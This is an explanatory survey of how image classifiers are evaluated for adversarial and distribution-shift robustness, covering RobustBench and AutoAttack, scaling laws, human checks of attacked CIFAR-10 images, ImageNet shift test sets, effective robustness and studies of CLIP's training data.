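When Croce and colleagues set up RobustBench in 2020, there were already more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, and it was often unclear which of the proposed defences worked. Many only made the usual attacks fail, without making the network robust. For example, a defence may round pixel values to a few levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel then usually leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. Images that fool the network still exist, and an attacker can find them by replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.

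An attack designed around a particular defence is called adaptive. Researchers who proposed defences had difficulty testing them with such attacks, since they had to try their best to break their own work. Croce and colleagues cite a review in which Florian Tramèr and others examined defences whose inventors had tried adaptive attacks, and broke many of these defences with better adaptive attacks.

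Two defences at the bottom of the RobustBench list for CIFAR-10, published at leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, have robust accuracies of 0.28% and 0.26%, hardly better than no defence. A third has a robust accuracy of 18.50% under the standard attack and 7.40% under a more persistent one. An adaptive attack reduced the robust accuracy of a related network with the same defence to 0.16%.

### AutoAttack and the entry rules

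RobustBench tests every network with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn. Each works only on the images that the previous ones failed to break:

- A version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size and raises the usual training loss.
- The same method with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class.
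- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and tries out changes to see how the network's output responds.

The second loss, the difference of logits ratio, is designed for networks that produce very large scores. When one class has a probability of almost exactly 1, the gradient of the usual loss can become too small for a computer to represent. The ratio divides the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. With scores of 4 for cat (the correct class), 2 for dog and 0 for frog, it is (4 − 2)/(4 − 0) = 0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves the ratio at 0.5, so inflated scores do not protect a network from the attack. The attacker tries to push the ratio below zero, which means another class scores higher than the correct one.

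AutoAttack has no settings to tune, so nobody can weaken it by accident. Croce and colleagues found that it lowered the published robust accuracy of almost every defence they tested. To keep the RobustBench ranking reliable, they exclude networks whose gradients are generally zero, networks that make random choices while classifying, and networks that solve an optimisation problem for each image. Random choices make gradients noisy and can change the answer from one run to the next, while an optimisation loop makes gradients very slow to compute. These rules also exclude some defences that work, and RobustBench acknowledges that a few of the excluded types have provable guarantees.

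A fixed attack invites defences that happen to beat it, so the ranking also accepts results from adaptive attacks and sorts networks by the lowest figure known. MeanSparse, an operator that researchers add to a finished network, shows why this is necessary:

| Network to which MeanSparse was added | Robust accuracy without it | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, under an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
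| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

The apparent gain disappears in all three cases. The uncorrected 75.28% is still cited as the CIFAR-10 record, for example in the comparison in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026).

### The best scores since 2018

The table gives the best robust accuracy by year of publication, leaving out years without an improvement. All figures are for a limit of 8/255. Those up to 2024 come from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 rankings as of April 2026.

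| Dataset | Year | Training data beyond the dataset | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2018 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2019 | Extra photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2020 | Extra photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2021 | Extra photographs | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2024 | 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |
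| CIFAR-10 | 2025 | 50 million synthetic images | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2019 | Extra photographs | 59.23% | 28.42% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2020 | Extra photographs | 69.15% | 36.88% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2025 | Synthetic images | 82.45% | 44.07% |

The 2025 figures come from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025). They ran AutoAttack themselves, and their networks were not in the ranking in April 2026, so the figures lack the independent check that the other entries have had. The networks are standard transformers without an added defensive component, which makes a collapse like MeanSparse's less likely.

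Much of the progress since 2021 came with synthetic images, which researchers produce in bulk with image generators trained on the CIFAR photographs. Network design has mattered too. Wu and colleagues used a sixth as many distinct synthetic images as Bartoldson and colleagues and reached higher robust accuracy, though they also trained for a very long time.

On ImageNet, *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reported 47.60% robust accuracy for its largest network and quoted 47.42% for a competing transformer. Swin-L, a larger transformer of the same type as that competitor, has since reached 62.3%, according to figures that Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) checked on 1,000 validation images in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. The standard error for a sample of that size is 1.5 points. Attacks on ImageNet may change each pixel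 value by only half as much as attacks on CIFAR-10, so 62.3% on ImageNet and 74.97% on CIFAR-10 are weak evidence of which dataset is easier to defend.

### Sampling error and the step from 70.69% to 71.07%

In 2023, one group reached 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. A second group changed the architecture of that network and reached 71.07%, a difference of 38 images out of 10,000, which put the new network at the top of the RobustBench ranking.

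Each score has a standard error of about 0.46 points, so a lead of 0.38 points could easily be due to chance if the two networks had been tested on separate samples. Because they were tested on the same images, a paired comparison is more precise. Its standard error is about √m images, where m is the number of images that only one of the two networks gets right. A lead of 38 images is two standard errors if m is 361, which means about 200 images that only the new network got right and 160 that only the old one did. If m is 1,000, the same lead is only 1.2 standard errors. The ranking lists only totals, so m is unknown, and the lead may or may not mean that the new network is better on this kind of image.

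Even a small m would not show that the new architecture caused the gain. When Wu and colleagues varied only the TRADES weight β for one of their transformers, its robust accuracy ranged from 70.69% to 71.31%, a difference larger than that gain. They report these trials on the test images, so the accuracy of the settings they chose may also be slightly inflated by chance.

The later increases are less likely to be sampling noise. The rise from 71.07% to 73.71% is 264 images, or about four standard errors even if the two results are treated as coming from separate samples. The rise from 73.71% to 74.97% is two standard errors under the same cautious assumption, and probably more in a paired comparison.

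### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks seldom mention how accurate the same network would have been with ordinary training. Bunzel looked this up for nearly all of the 186 robust networks on RobustBench and averaged the differences:

| Ranking | Networks | Average clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Average loss of clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 |
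| CIFAR-10, total change of 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 |

Bunzel found no published figure for the exact architecture of about half of the networks and used the figure for a similar one. With exact matches only, the loss on CIFAR-100 is 14.0 points, but this is based on only ten networks. The true loss may be larger than the table's figures, because many of the robust networks had extra training data, unlike the ordinary CIFAR networks they were compared with.

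The best robust networks lose less accuracy on clean images. Wu and colleagues' network classifies 95.76% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, close to the 96.0% of an ordinary Wide ResNet. The best ordinary network reaches 99.5%, which is 3.7 points higher, so Wu and colleagues' network makes more than eight times as many errors.

### Scaling laws that level off near 90%

With a score of 74% after years of work on a small dataset, the natural question is whether more computing power would finish the job. Bartoldson and colleagues trained Wide ResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, in more than 230 runs. They also varied the quality of the images by using several generators and settings. They then fitted formulas that predict the loss under attack. For ideal synthetic images, statistically indistinguishable from real ones, their main formula is

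L(N, D) = A/N^a + B/D^b + E,

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training images, and A, B, E, a and b are constants estimated from the runs. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second, but E remains. Poorer images raise E. Converted to accuracy, the remaining loss corresponds to about 90%.

The formula implied that the network that scored 70.69% was too large for the computation spent on it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, and it scored 71.59%. For their best result, 73.71%, they trained a network larger than either on 500 million samples. They used 300 million different synthetic images, some of them twice, and mixed in one real CIFAR-10 photograph for every seven synthetic ones.

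The 90% ceiling is less certain than these results because it lies 16 points above anything measured. A second formula gave a similar remaining loss (0.52 against 0.48), but it also assumes that the loss settles at a constant. All the networks were Wide ResNets, and the constants may differ for transformers. The exact ceiling has limited practical importance, however, because getting close to it would take an estimated 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024.

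### Fooling images that people also misread

The limit of 8/255 is supposed to be small enough that the original label still fits the altered image. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this on the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three team members and GPT-4 assigned each attacked image to one of the ten classes and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people later classified the clean versions too.

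The three people classified 64% of the attacked images correctly on average, and GPT-4 classified 44% correctly. All three did at least 21% worse on the attacked images than on the clean ones. The attack had made the labelled object unclear in some pictures, and in others it had produced a recognisable object of another class, such as something that looks like a deer in a picture labelled "horse".

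The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images. In 39% of them, the network and most of the people had agreed on the same wrong class. The network had classified 10,000 − 2,629 = 7,371 images correctly, so without the invalid ones its robust accuracy is

7,371 / (10,000 − 727) = 7,371 / 9,273 = 79.49%.

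Assuming people would classify all of those 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the full set is 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues note that this is close to the ceiling in their scaling laws, and suggest that invalid images explain the ceiling.

That explanation is plausible, but the two figures measure different things, because the people only saw images made to fool the network. An attack aimed at a person's own visual system might reduce their accuracy much further, but nobody knows how to run one properly. All three people belonged to the research team and knew that every image in the set had fooled the network. Nobody checked the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, some of which may also be invalid. As with the expert review of ImageNet mistakes, checking only the failures could hardly have lowered the network's score.

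The network's clean accuracy is 93.68%, so it misclassifies at least 632 of the 2,629 images even without an attack. Some of these may also be hard for people to classify.

The 727 images cannot be deleted from the benchmark for everyone, because an attack on a different network produces different images. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work by Guy Gaziv and others in which images made to fool robust networks misled people more easily than images made to fool ordinary ones. If that holds generally, then as networks improve, a growing share of the remaining "errors" will be images whose label no longer fits. A network could in principle still score 100% by sticking to the original labels, but it would have to label as horses some pictures that people see as deer.

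### Robust ImageNet networks and human categories

Robust networks and people are fooled by some of the same images, so they might also sort images in similar ways. Reznik and colleagues tested this with four networks trained on ImageNet to withstand changes of 4/255: ResNet-101, ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L.

They created images on which two of these networks disagree. For each pair, they assigned a different class to each network, such as "lion" to one and "race car" to the other. A search program then adjusted the input of BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, until each network gave a high probability to its assigned class. Using a generator kept the images looking like objects, whereas searching over pixel values directly often produces patterns that people can't recognise. Six pairs of networks, 56 ordered pairs of classes and three images for each combination gave 1,008 images.

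Sixty people recruited online each judged 168 of the images. They chose between the two assigned classes without a time limit and stated whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. Every image received ten judgments.

| Network | Robust accuracy (1,000 images) | Agreement with people on images made using that network |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 42.2% | 51.3% |
| ViT-B | 49.7% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 60.1% | 50.8% |
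| Swin-L | 62.3% | 49.3% |

Each person's answer matched the majority choice of the other participants 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Networks did no better than chance even on images where all ten people agreed.

However, an average of 50% across the four networks follows from the design. The two networks being compared always disagree, and the person has to pick one of their two answers, so exactly one network matches the person each time. The experiment could have found a single network that matched people's choices far more often than the others, but none of the four stood out. If one had matched people 87% of the time, the other three would have averaged about 38%.

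Images made using other networks are more informative, because the design does not fix the average for them. The four networks agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time on these images. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other RobustBench networks that were not used to make the images. These networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Among the 17, higher robust accuracy was not associated with closer agreement.

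These images differ from any photograph by far more than the 4/255 limit, so the results do not contradict the networks' robustness scores. They show that stable predictions near ordinary photographs do little to determine where the class boundaries lie elsewhere. The experiment covers only eight classes and includes no ordinary networks, so it cannot show whether adversarial training brought the networks closer to human judgments. Earlier work on CIFAR-10 by Tal Golan, one of the team, and others suggests that it does help. When a robust and an ordinary network disagreed, people tended to agree with the robust one.

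### The dispute over the threat model

The main argument for the pixel limit is that it makes robustness a precise problem. Anyone can refute a claimed score by producing an allowed change that fools the network, and a computer can quickly check that the change is within the limit and the prediction is wrong. Without this limit, the failures of the early defences would have been much harder to demonstrate. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small changes necessary but not sufficient, and note that work continues on limits closer to human perception, such as limits that allow small rotations or shifts in colour.

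Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) that perturbations of 8/255 are unrealistically large and that a simple filter would catch the altered images. They computed the Fourier transform of each image, which describes it as a sum of wave patterns, and trained a standard classifier on the transforms to tell attacked images from clean ones. They multiplied the share of images on which an attack succeeded by the share of attacked images that this detector missed.

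On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack fooled an undefended Wide ResNet on every image, but a detector caught all of the attacked images in the sample. Two older attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, look for the smallest change that will fool the network. They also succeeded every time, and the detector missed 53% and 43% of their images, respectively. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that AutoAttack would rarely succeed in practice.

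The comparison depends heavily on the choice of network. A much smaller change is enough to fool an undefended network, so using the full 8/255 makes AutoAttack easier to detect there than it needs to be. The limit exists to test networks that withstand smaller changes. The attacks also weren't designed to evade the detector, and the history of early defences gives little reason to trust a detector tested only against such attacks. The published scores imply that it also flagged roughly 8% of the clean CIFAR-10 images, assuming equal numbers of clean and attacked images in the test.

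The second criticism is that results on tiny images do not carry over to larger ones. Lorenz and colleagues shrank ImageNet pictures to several sizes and found AutoAttack easier to detect at higher resolutions. Using only the images, their detector missed 11% of the attacked ones at 32×32 pixels and about 4% at 64×64. The experiment measured how detectable the attack is, not how robust a network is, and the largest images were 128×128. Still, it gives some reason for caution about applying a CIFAR-10 ranking to systems that use ordinary photographs.

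*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) answers that RobustBench is widely recognised and challenging, and that a top rank is compelling evidence for a method. Its authors had networks in the ranking, however, and a test can be hard to beat without being realistic. Human raters provided better evidence for Lorenz and colleagues' first charge three years later. If 727 of 10,000 images no longer show the labelled object, then 8/255 is too large for some CIFAR-10 pictures, whether or not a filter can detect the change.

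### Attacks outside the training limit

A real attacker does not have to keep pixel changes within a limit, so it matters whether robustness within the limit extends to other changes. The 2022 paper lists earlier findings that it often does not. Networks that withstand small changes to every pixel still fail when someone shifts or rotates the image. Training against changes limited by one measure of size can reduce robustness to changes limited by another.

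In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 ImageNet classifiers on altered images, with no limit on the size of the alteration. They overlaid coloured geometric masks, pasted in objects, and used the ImageNet-C corruptions and a set of artistic renditions. For each type of alteration, they measured the share of correctly classified images that the classifier then got wrong. Because these attacks are the same for every network, they are weaker than a search for alterations that fool one particular network, and closer to a corruption test.

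This attack success rate fell by about 3 points for every tenfold increase in training images and by 13 points for every tenfold increase in weights. Larger networks in the sample tended to have more training data, so each figure includes some of the other factor's effect. The best network, the largest version of DINOv2, failed on 10.3% of the images. Its makers trained it on carefully selected images, and it did better than several networks trained on over a hundred times as much data.

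To test whether training against one attack also helps against similar ones, Zimmerli and colleagues retrained three ResNet-50 networks on images with masks over half of them. The networks were then robust to masks with a different structure but not to masks in new colours. Mintun and colleagues had similarly found that training helped mainly with corruptions that resembled what the networks had been trained on.

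Six people who classified masked pictures from ten easy ImageNet classes stayed above 93% accuracy even with the most opaque masks. Most of the networks tested alongside them began to fail with the lightest masks. The exception was one of several that Zimmerli and colleagues had retrained on masks.

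## ImageNet classes in unfamiliar images

The attacks in RobustBench all alter an ordinary photograph, but classifiers also fail on unaltered pictures, such as a chair lying on its side or a pencil drawing of a dog. Four test sets contain pictures like these of classes that ImageNet networks are already trained to recognize. ImageNetV2 follows ImageNet's original collection process as closely as possible, whereas these four sets deliberately depart from it.

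### Four test sets and what each one varies

Photographs on the web tend to show objects the right way up and in their usual places. Andrei Barbu and colleagues made ObjectNet in 2019 to avoid this bias. According to *Spoken ObjectNet* (2021), they collected new images instead of reusing ones from the web, and they controlled the camera's viewpoint. They also varied the object's pose and background. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) describes the objects as indoor things that many people own and can move, and that are not very large, very small, fragile or dangerous. ObjectNet's licence forbids training on its images. The best networks of the time did about 40 to 45% worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

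For ImageNet-A, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded labelled images from Flickr, DuckDuckGo, iNaturalist and other sites, and kept those that a ResNet-50 misclassified. ImageNet-R, from *The Many Faces of Robustness*, contains images of sculptures, paintings and other artistic renditions. ImageNet-Sketch, which Haohan Wang and colleagues published in 2019, contains sketches of every ImageNet class.

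| Test set | What differs from ImageNet | Images | Classes shared with ImageNet | Early result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | Pose, background, viewpoint | 18,574 in the shared classes | 113 | About 40–45% below ImageNet |
| ImageNet-A | Only a ResNet-50's mistakes | 7,500 | 200 | Near 0.5% (chance) for networks weaker than ResNet-50 |
| ImageNet-R | Artistic renditions | 30,000 | 200 | 57.8% for the best network without extra data (2020) |
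| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | 50,889 | 1,000 | About 14% for an ordinary network with 68% clean accuracy |

Choosing among 200 classes is easier than choosing among 1,000, so a score on ImageNet-A or ImageNet-R is comparable only with clean accuracy on the same 200 classes.

The drop on ObjectNet may have more than one cause. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) argues that Barbu and colleagues tested the networks on whole scenes, often containing several objects, although the networks had mostly learned from ImageNet to recognise single objects. If so, clutter rather than pose or viewpoint could explain part of the drop. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, cite a reanalysis by Ali Borji that found possible problems with the labels, but a substantial drop remained after he allowed for them.

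### Selecting images by one network's mistakes

ResNet-50 scores zero on ImageNet-A by design, so its score is not a measurement of anything. The selection also affects other networks, depending on how many mistakes they share with ResNet-50. For a network B,

accuracy on the selected images = 1 − (share of ResNet-50's mistakes that B also makes).

Suppose ResNet-50 and two other networks each misclassify 250 of 1,000 candidate photographs, and the test set consists of the 250 that ResNet-50 misclassifies. ResNet-50 scores 0% on this test set. A similar network that misclassifies 200 of these photographs scores 20%, and a network of a different design that misclassifies only 100 of them scores 60%, although all three networks are equally accurate on the full set of candidates.

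Taori and colleagues saw the effect of this selection when they plotted accuracy on ImageNet-A against accuracy on ImageNet. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that point, each further percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. On test sets built without such a filter, the initial drop in accuracy is smaller, but later networks close the gap slowly.

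A comparison on ImageNet-A therefore measures both how well a network handles difficult photographs and how little it resembles a ResNet-50. If a vision transformer beats a convolutional network by 20 points, some of the lead may come from its being less like a ResNet-50. The same thing happened with Swag, a multiple-choice test of common sense in language that its makers had filtered against existing models. At publication, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later, a new kind of language model, BERT, scored 86%.

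The filter also lets in mislabelled images, because a correct prediction counts as a mistake when the label is wrong. This would fit Volkov and colleagues' estimate that ImageNet-A had the highest share of mislabelled images among the derived sets they checked.

### Effective robustness

Accuracy on a shifted test set rises with accuracy on the standard one, so a high shifted score may only mean that the model is good in general. In an example from Taori and colleagues, model A gets 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, while model B gets 90% and 76%. B has the better shifted score, but it loses 14 points and A loses only five.

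To separate the two effects, they first fit a curve β to ordinary models, which have no special robustness training. For a clean accuracy x, β(x) is the shifted accuracy that an ordinary model would be expected to reach. The effective robustness of a model f is

ρ(f) = shifted accuracy of f − β(clean accuracy of f).

They fit the curve as a straight line on the logit scale, which replaces an accuracy p by ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer:

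logit(β(x)) = a × logit(x) + b.

Suppose the fit gives a = 1 and b = −0.69, so the shift halves the odds. Model A's clean accuracy of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. Halving them gives 2 to 1, or 66.7%, so A's effective robustness is 75 − 66.7 = +8.3 points. Halving B's odds from 9 to 4.5 gives 81.8%, so its effective robustness is 76 − 81.8 = −5.8 points. Under this fit, B is less robust than an ordinary model with the same clean accuracy.

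A model can gain effective robustness by getting worse on clean images, because the curve then predicts lower accuracy on the shifted ones. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy when a robustness method is added to a given model. A useful method should raise both. Adversarial training shows why both measures are needed. In one test, networks were scored on whichever of several nearly identical video frames they classified worst. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the same network with ordinary training.

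### The survey of 204 models

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The models include 78 ordinary models, 86 with some robustness method and 30 trained on much more data than ImageNet. Seven of the conditions use unmodified images, including ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A.

Among ordinary models, clean accuracy predicted shifted accuracy almost perfectly. A line fitted on the logit scale accounted for nearly all the variation in shifted accuracy on ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00) and 95% of it on ObjectNet. Most robustness methods left a model on or near that line, so any gain in its shifted accuracy was about what its clean accuracy predicted. Effective robustness, meaning accuracy above the line, was weakly related, if at all, to robustness against computed changes. Across the other models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness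 to image corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks.

Extra training data was the only measure that helped on several kinds of natural shift, and it did not always help. Noisy Student, trained with 300 million additional images, lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, where the curve predicted a loss of 8.6. A ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.2 points. Taori and colleagues also trained networks on as little as a thirty-second of ImageNet, or on 125 of its classes. These networks were less accurate but still followed the curve. The amount of data therefore matters less for robustness than what the data contributes, at least at ImageNet's scale and below.

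ImageNet-R is the main exception to the survey's discouraging result. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix, two of the augmentation methods tested on ImageNet-C, gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R. One adversarially trained network reached 22.7 points, although it was only 5.7 points more accurate on ImageNet-R than its ordinary counterpart. If that counterpart lies on the curve, the other 17 points come from the adversarially trained network's lower clean accuracy, which reduced its predicted accuracy on ImageNet-R. The best model trained with extra data reached 29.1 points.

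A plausible reason is that renditions keep an object's shape but lose its natural texture, and that both kinds of training make texture a less reliable cue. The same methods had no comparable effect on new photographs. Hendrycks and his co-authors similarly found in *The Many Faces of Robustness* that no method helped on every kind of shift. A claim that a method "improves robustness" is hard to interpret unless it names the shift.

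### CLIP as a test case

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, lies far above the line. It consists of an image network and a text network, trained on 400 million captioned web images to give matching images and captions similar outputs. To classify an image, researchers write a caption for every class, such as "a photo of a dog", and use CLIP to find the caption that matches the image best. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no further training on the labelled dataset.

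In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) compared versions of CLIP that had the same small vision transformer but were trained on different images. One training set, LAION-200M, is LAION-400M with duplicates and near-duplicates removed.

| Training images | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
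|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 400 million | 63.4% | 44.1% | 31.4% | 69.2% | 42.3% |
| LAION-400M | 62.9% | 43.9% | 21.6% | 73.5% | 49.4% |
| LAION-200M | 62.1% | 44.8% | 21.7% | 72.6% | 48.6% |
| LAION-200M and ImageNet | 68.7% | 44.0% | 23.3% | 72.9% | 50.2% |
| The same, without 8.3 million images resembling ImageNet-Sketch | 68.3% | 44.1% | 22.7% | 69.4% | 44.8% |
| The same, without 12.4 million images resembling any of six test sets | 68.1% | 44.4% | 22.2% | 67.9% | 44.1% |

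The first two rows suggest that training data matters a great deal. The two models have almost the same clean accuracy, but OpenAI's is ten points better on ImageNet-A and seven points worse on ImageNet-Sketch. Alex Fang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2022. According to a later paper by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, Fang's group attributed CLIP's robustness mainly to the kind of images it was trained on, and very little to the captions, the training objective or the number of images.

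The fourth row shows a weakness in effective robustness as a measure. Adding the ImageNet training images raised clean accuracy by 6.5 points and left ObjectNet accuracy about the same. Because the curve predicts a higher ObjectNet score at higher clean accuracy, the model's effective robustness fell, though it handles unusual poses about as well as before. For a model that never trained on ImageNet, even the clean ImageNet images come from a different source than the training images. Some of its distance from the curve may mean only that it has not learned patterns specific to ImageNet.

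### Removing lookalikes from the training data

CLIP's training data may have included the test images or very similar ones. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP classified about 69% of the duplicated sketches correctly, but only 35% of those without a similar image in its training data.

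To test how much this mattered, they measured the similarity of two images as the cosine similarity of their outputs from a CLIP image network, which is 1 when the outputs point in the same direction. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and removed every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that one. They then trained CLIP again from scratch on the remaining images, which matched no sketch more closely than ImageNet does.

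Retraining CLIP without close lookalikes of the test images lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ordinary ImageNet network with the same clean accuracy, 68.3%, would score roughly 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, so the retrained model still had an effective robustness of about 31 points. The lookalikes had accounted for only about five of the original 36 points. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that CLIP must have learned more general features from the scale and diversity of its data.

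*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), by part of the same group, overturned that conclusion. Removing the pictures most similar to a given sketch of a dog leaves many other sketches in the training set, and CLIP can learn from those how drawings depict objects. The paper estimated that at least 6.4% of the images in the group's most heavily pruned training set were still renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training images.

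The new experiment removed the whole style from the training data. The team labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. They judged mainly by texture, counting images with fine, realistic texture as natural and images with flat or simplified texture as renditions. They used these labels to train classifiers to sort the rest, and set the thresholds so that about 98% of the images assigned to a group belonged there. This gave 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They trained CLIP on different selections of equal size and averaged its accuracy over five test sets of photographs, including ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, and seven of renditions, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

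| 57 million training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.6% | 40.7% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by almost half, while accuracy on photographs barely changed. Some of the test sets also contained stray photographs. After the team removed these, the model trained on natural images scored 17.8% on renditions and the one trained on the random sample scored 39.6%. The ratio between the accuracies of the two kinds of model stayed much the same from 4 million training images to 57 million, so the result probably also holds for the far larger training sets of current models.

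The 2024 paper describes the robustness of web-scale models as an illusion. The evidence for this is strong for drawings and paintings, since CLIP does well on them mainly because it trained on them. ImageNet-Sketch differs from the training data of an ImageNet network but hardly from CLIP's, so measuring CLIP against the curve for ordinary networks compares a model trained on drawings with models trained on very few. The description does not fit photographs, because on ImageNet-A, ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, the model trained only on natural images had about the same effective robustness as one trained on all kinds of images.

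Web photographs may include many overturned chairs and odd camera angles, in which case ObjectNet would not be new to CLIP either. That possibility is harder to test. In 2023 the group had already pointed out that the images in ImageNet-A do not form a recognisable type that a classifier could filter out, since all they have in common is that a ResNet-50 misclassified them.

Zimmerli and colleagues tested CLIP models on benchmarks including ImageNet-R. Most of the models did worse than the size of their training sets would suggest, especially those with the small architecture used in these experiments. The researchers suspect that poor data quality is the cause, but they did not vary data quality separately.

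### When clean accuracy stops predicting shifted accuracy

Measuring effective robustness requires a curve that fits ordinary models, and not every shift has one. John Miller and colleagues compared clean and shifted accuracy on many datasets in 2021. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2022) summarises their result as an almost systematic linear relation on the probit scale. It also cites an explanation by Horia Mania and Suvrit Sra, which requires that the same kinds of image be about equally common in both test sets and that a weaker model seldom be right where a stronger one is wrong. ImageNet-A breaks the first condition by design, which is consistent with the bend in its curve.

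Teney and colleagues show that models with higher clean accuracy can even do worse than others after the shift. One cause is a spurious correlation, a cue that goes with the right answer in training but not elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of cows photographed on grass and camels on sand. A model can raise its clean accuracy by learning the background, but it will then mistake other animals on grass for cows.

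Wrong training labels can make this worse. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes an experiment on handwritten digits whose colour usually gave away the label, though less reliably in the test set. When some training labels were wrong and the networks fitted them completely, higher clean accuracy went with lower shifted accuracy. With correct labels, or when training stopped early, the usual relation returned. ImageNet's training labels also contain many errors, but the close fits on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet suggest that no such reversal dominates there. In *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023), spurious correlations changed the relation between clean and shifted accuracy from a line to a crescent. They also made pairs of models agree more often than their accuracy warranted, so a method that uses this agreement to estimate shifted accuracy without labels would give estimates that are too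 high.

A straight line can also indicate a weak test. If cows stand on grass in both the original and new test sets, a model that relies on grass will do well on both. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive conditions under which a shift can expose a model's reliance on such spurious cues, and show that the strong positive relation between the two accuracies should then disappear. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined still show this relation, so they consider them unsuitable for testing whether a method removes spurious cues. The benchmarks can still be used to measure accuracy on new images.

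The average over a test set can also hide a subset of images on which the correlation between clean and shifted accuracy reverses. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds to thousands of models per dataset and recorded which test images each one classified correctly. They then used a program to search for a subset of a given size on which this correlation was as low as possible, and checked each subset on models not used in the search.

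On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation across models was +0.86 for the full set and −0.60 for a subset with 77% of the images. On photographs from wildlife cameras, it was +0.89 for the full set and −0.77 for a subset with 16% of the images. On a set of drawings, the search found a negative correlation only for about 6 to 8% of the images. In random subsets, the correlation stayed positive. In subsets of the images misclassified most often, it was near zero, so general difficulty does not explain the reversals.

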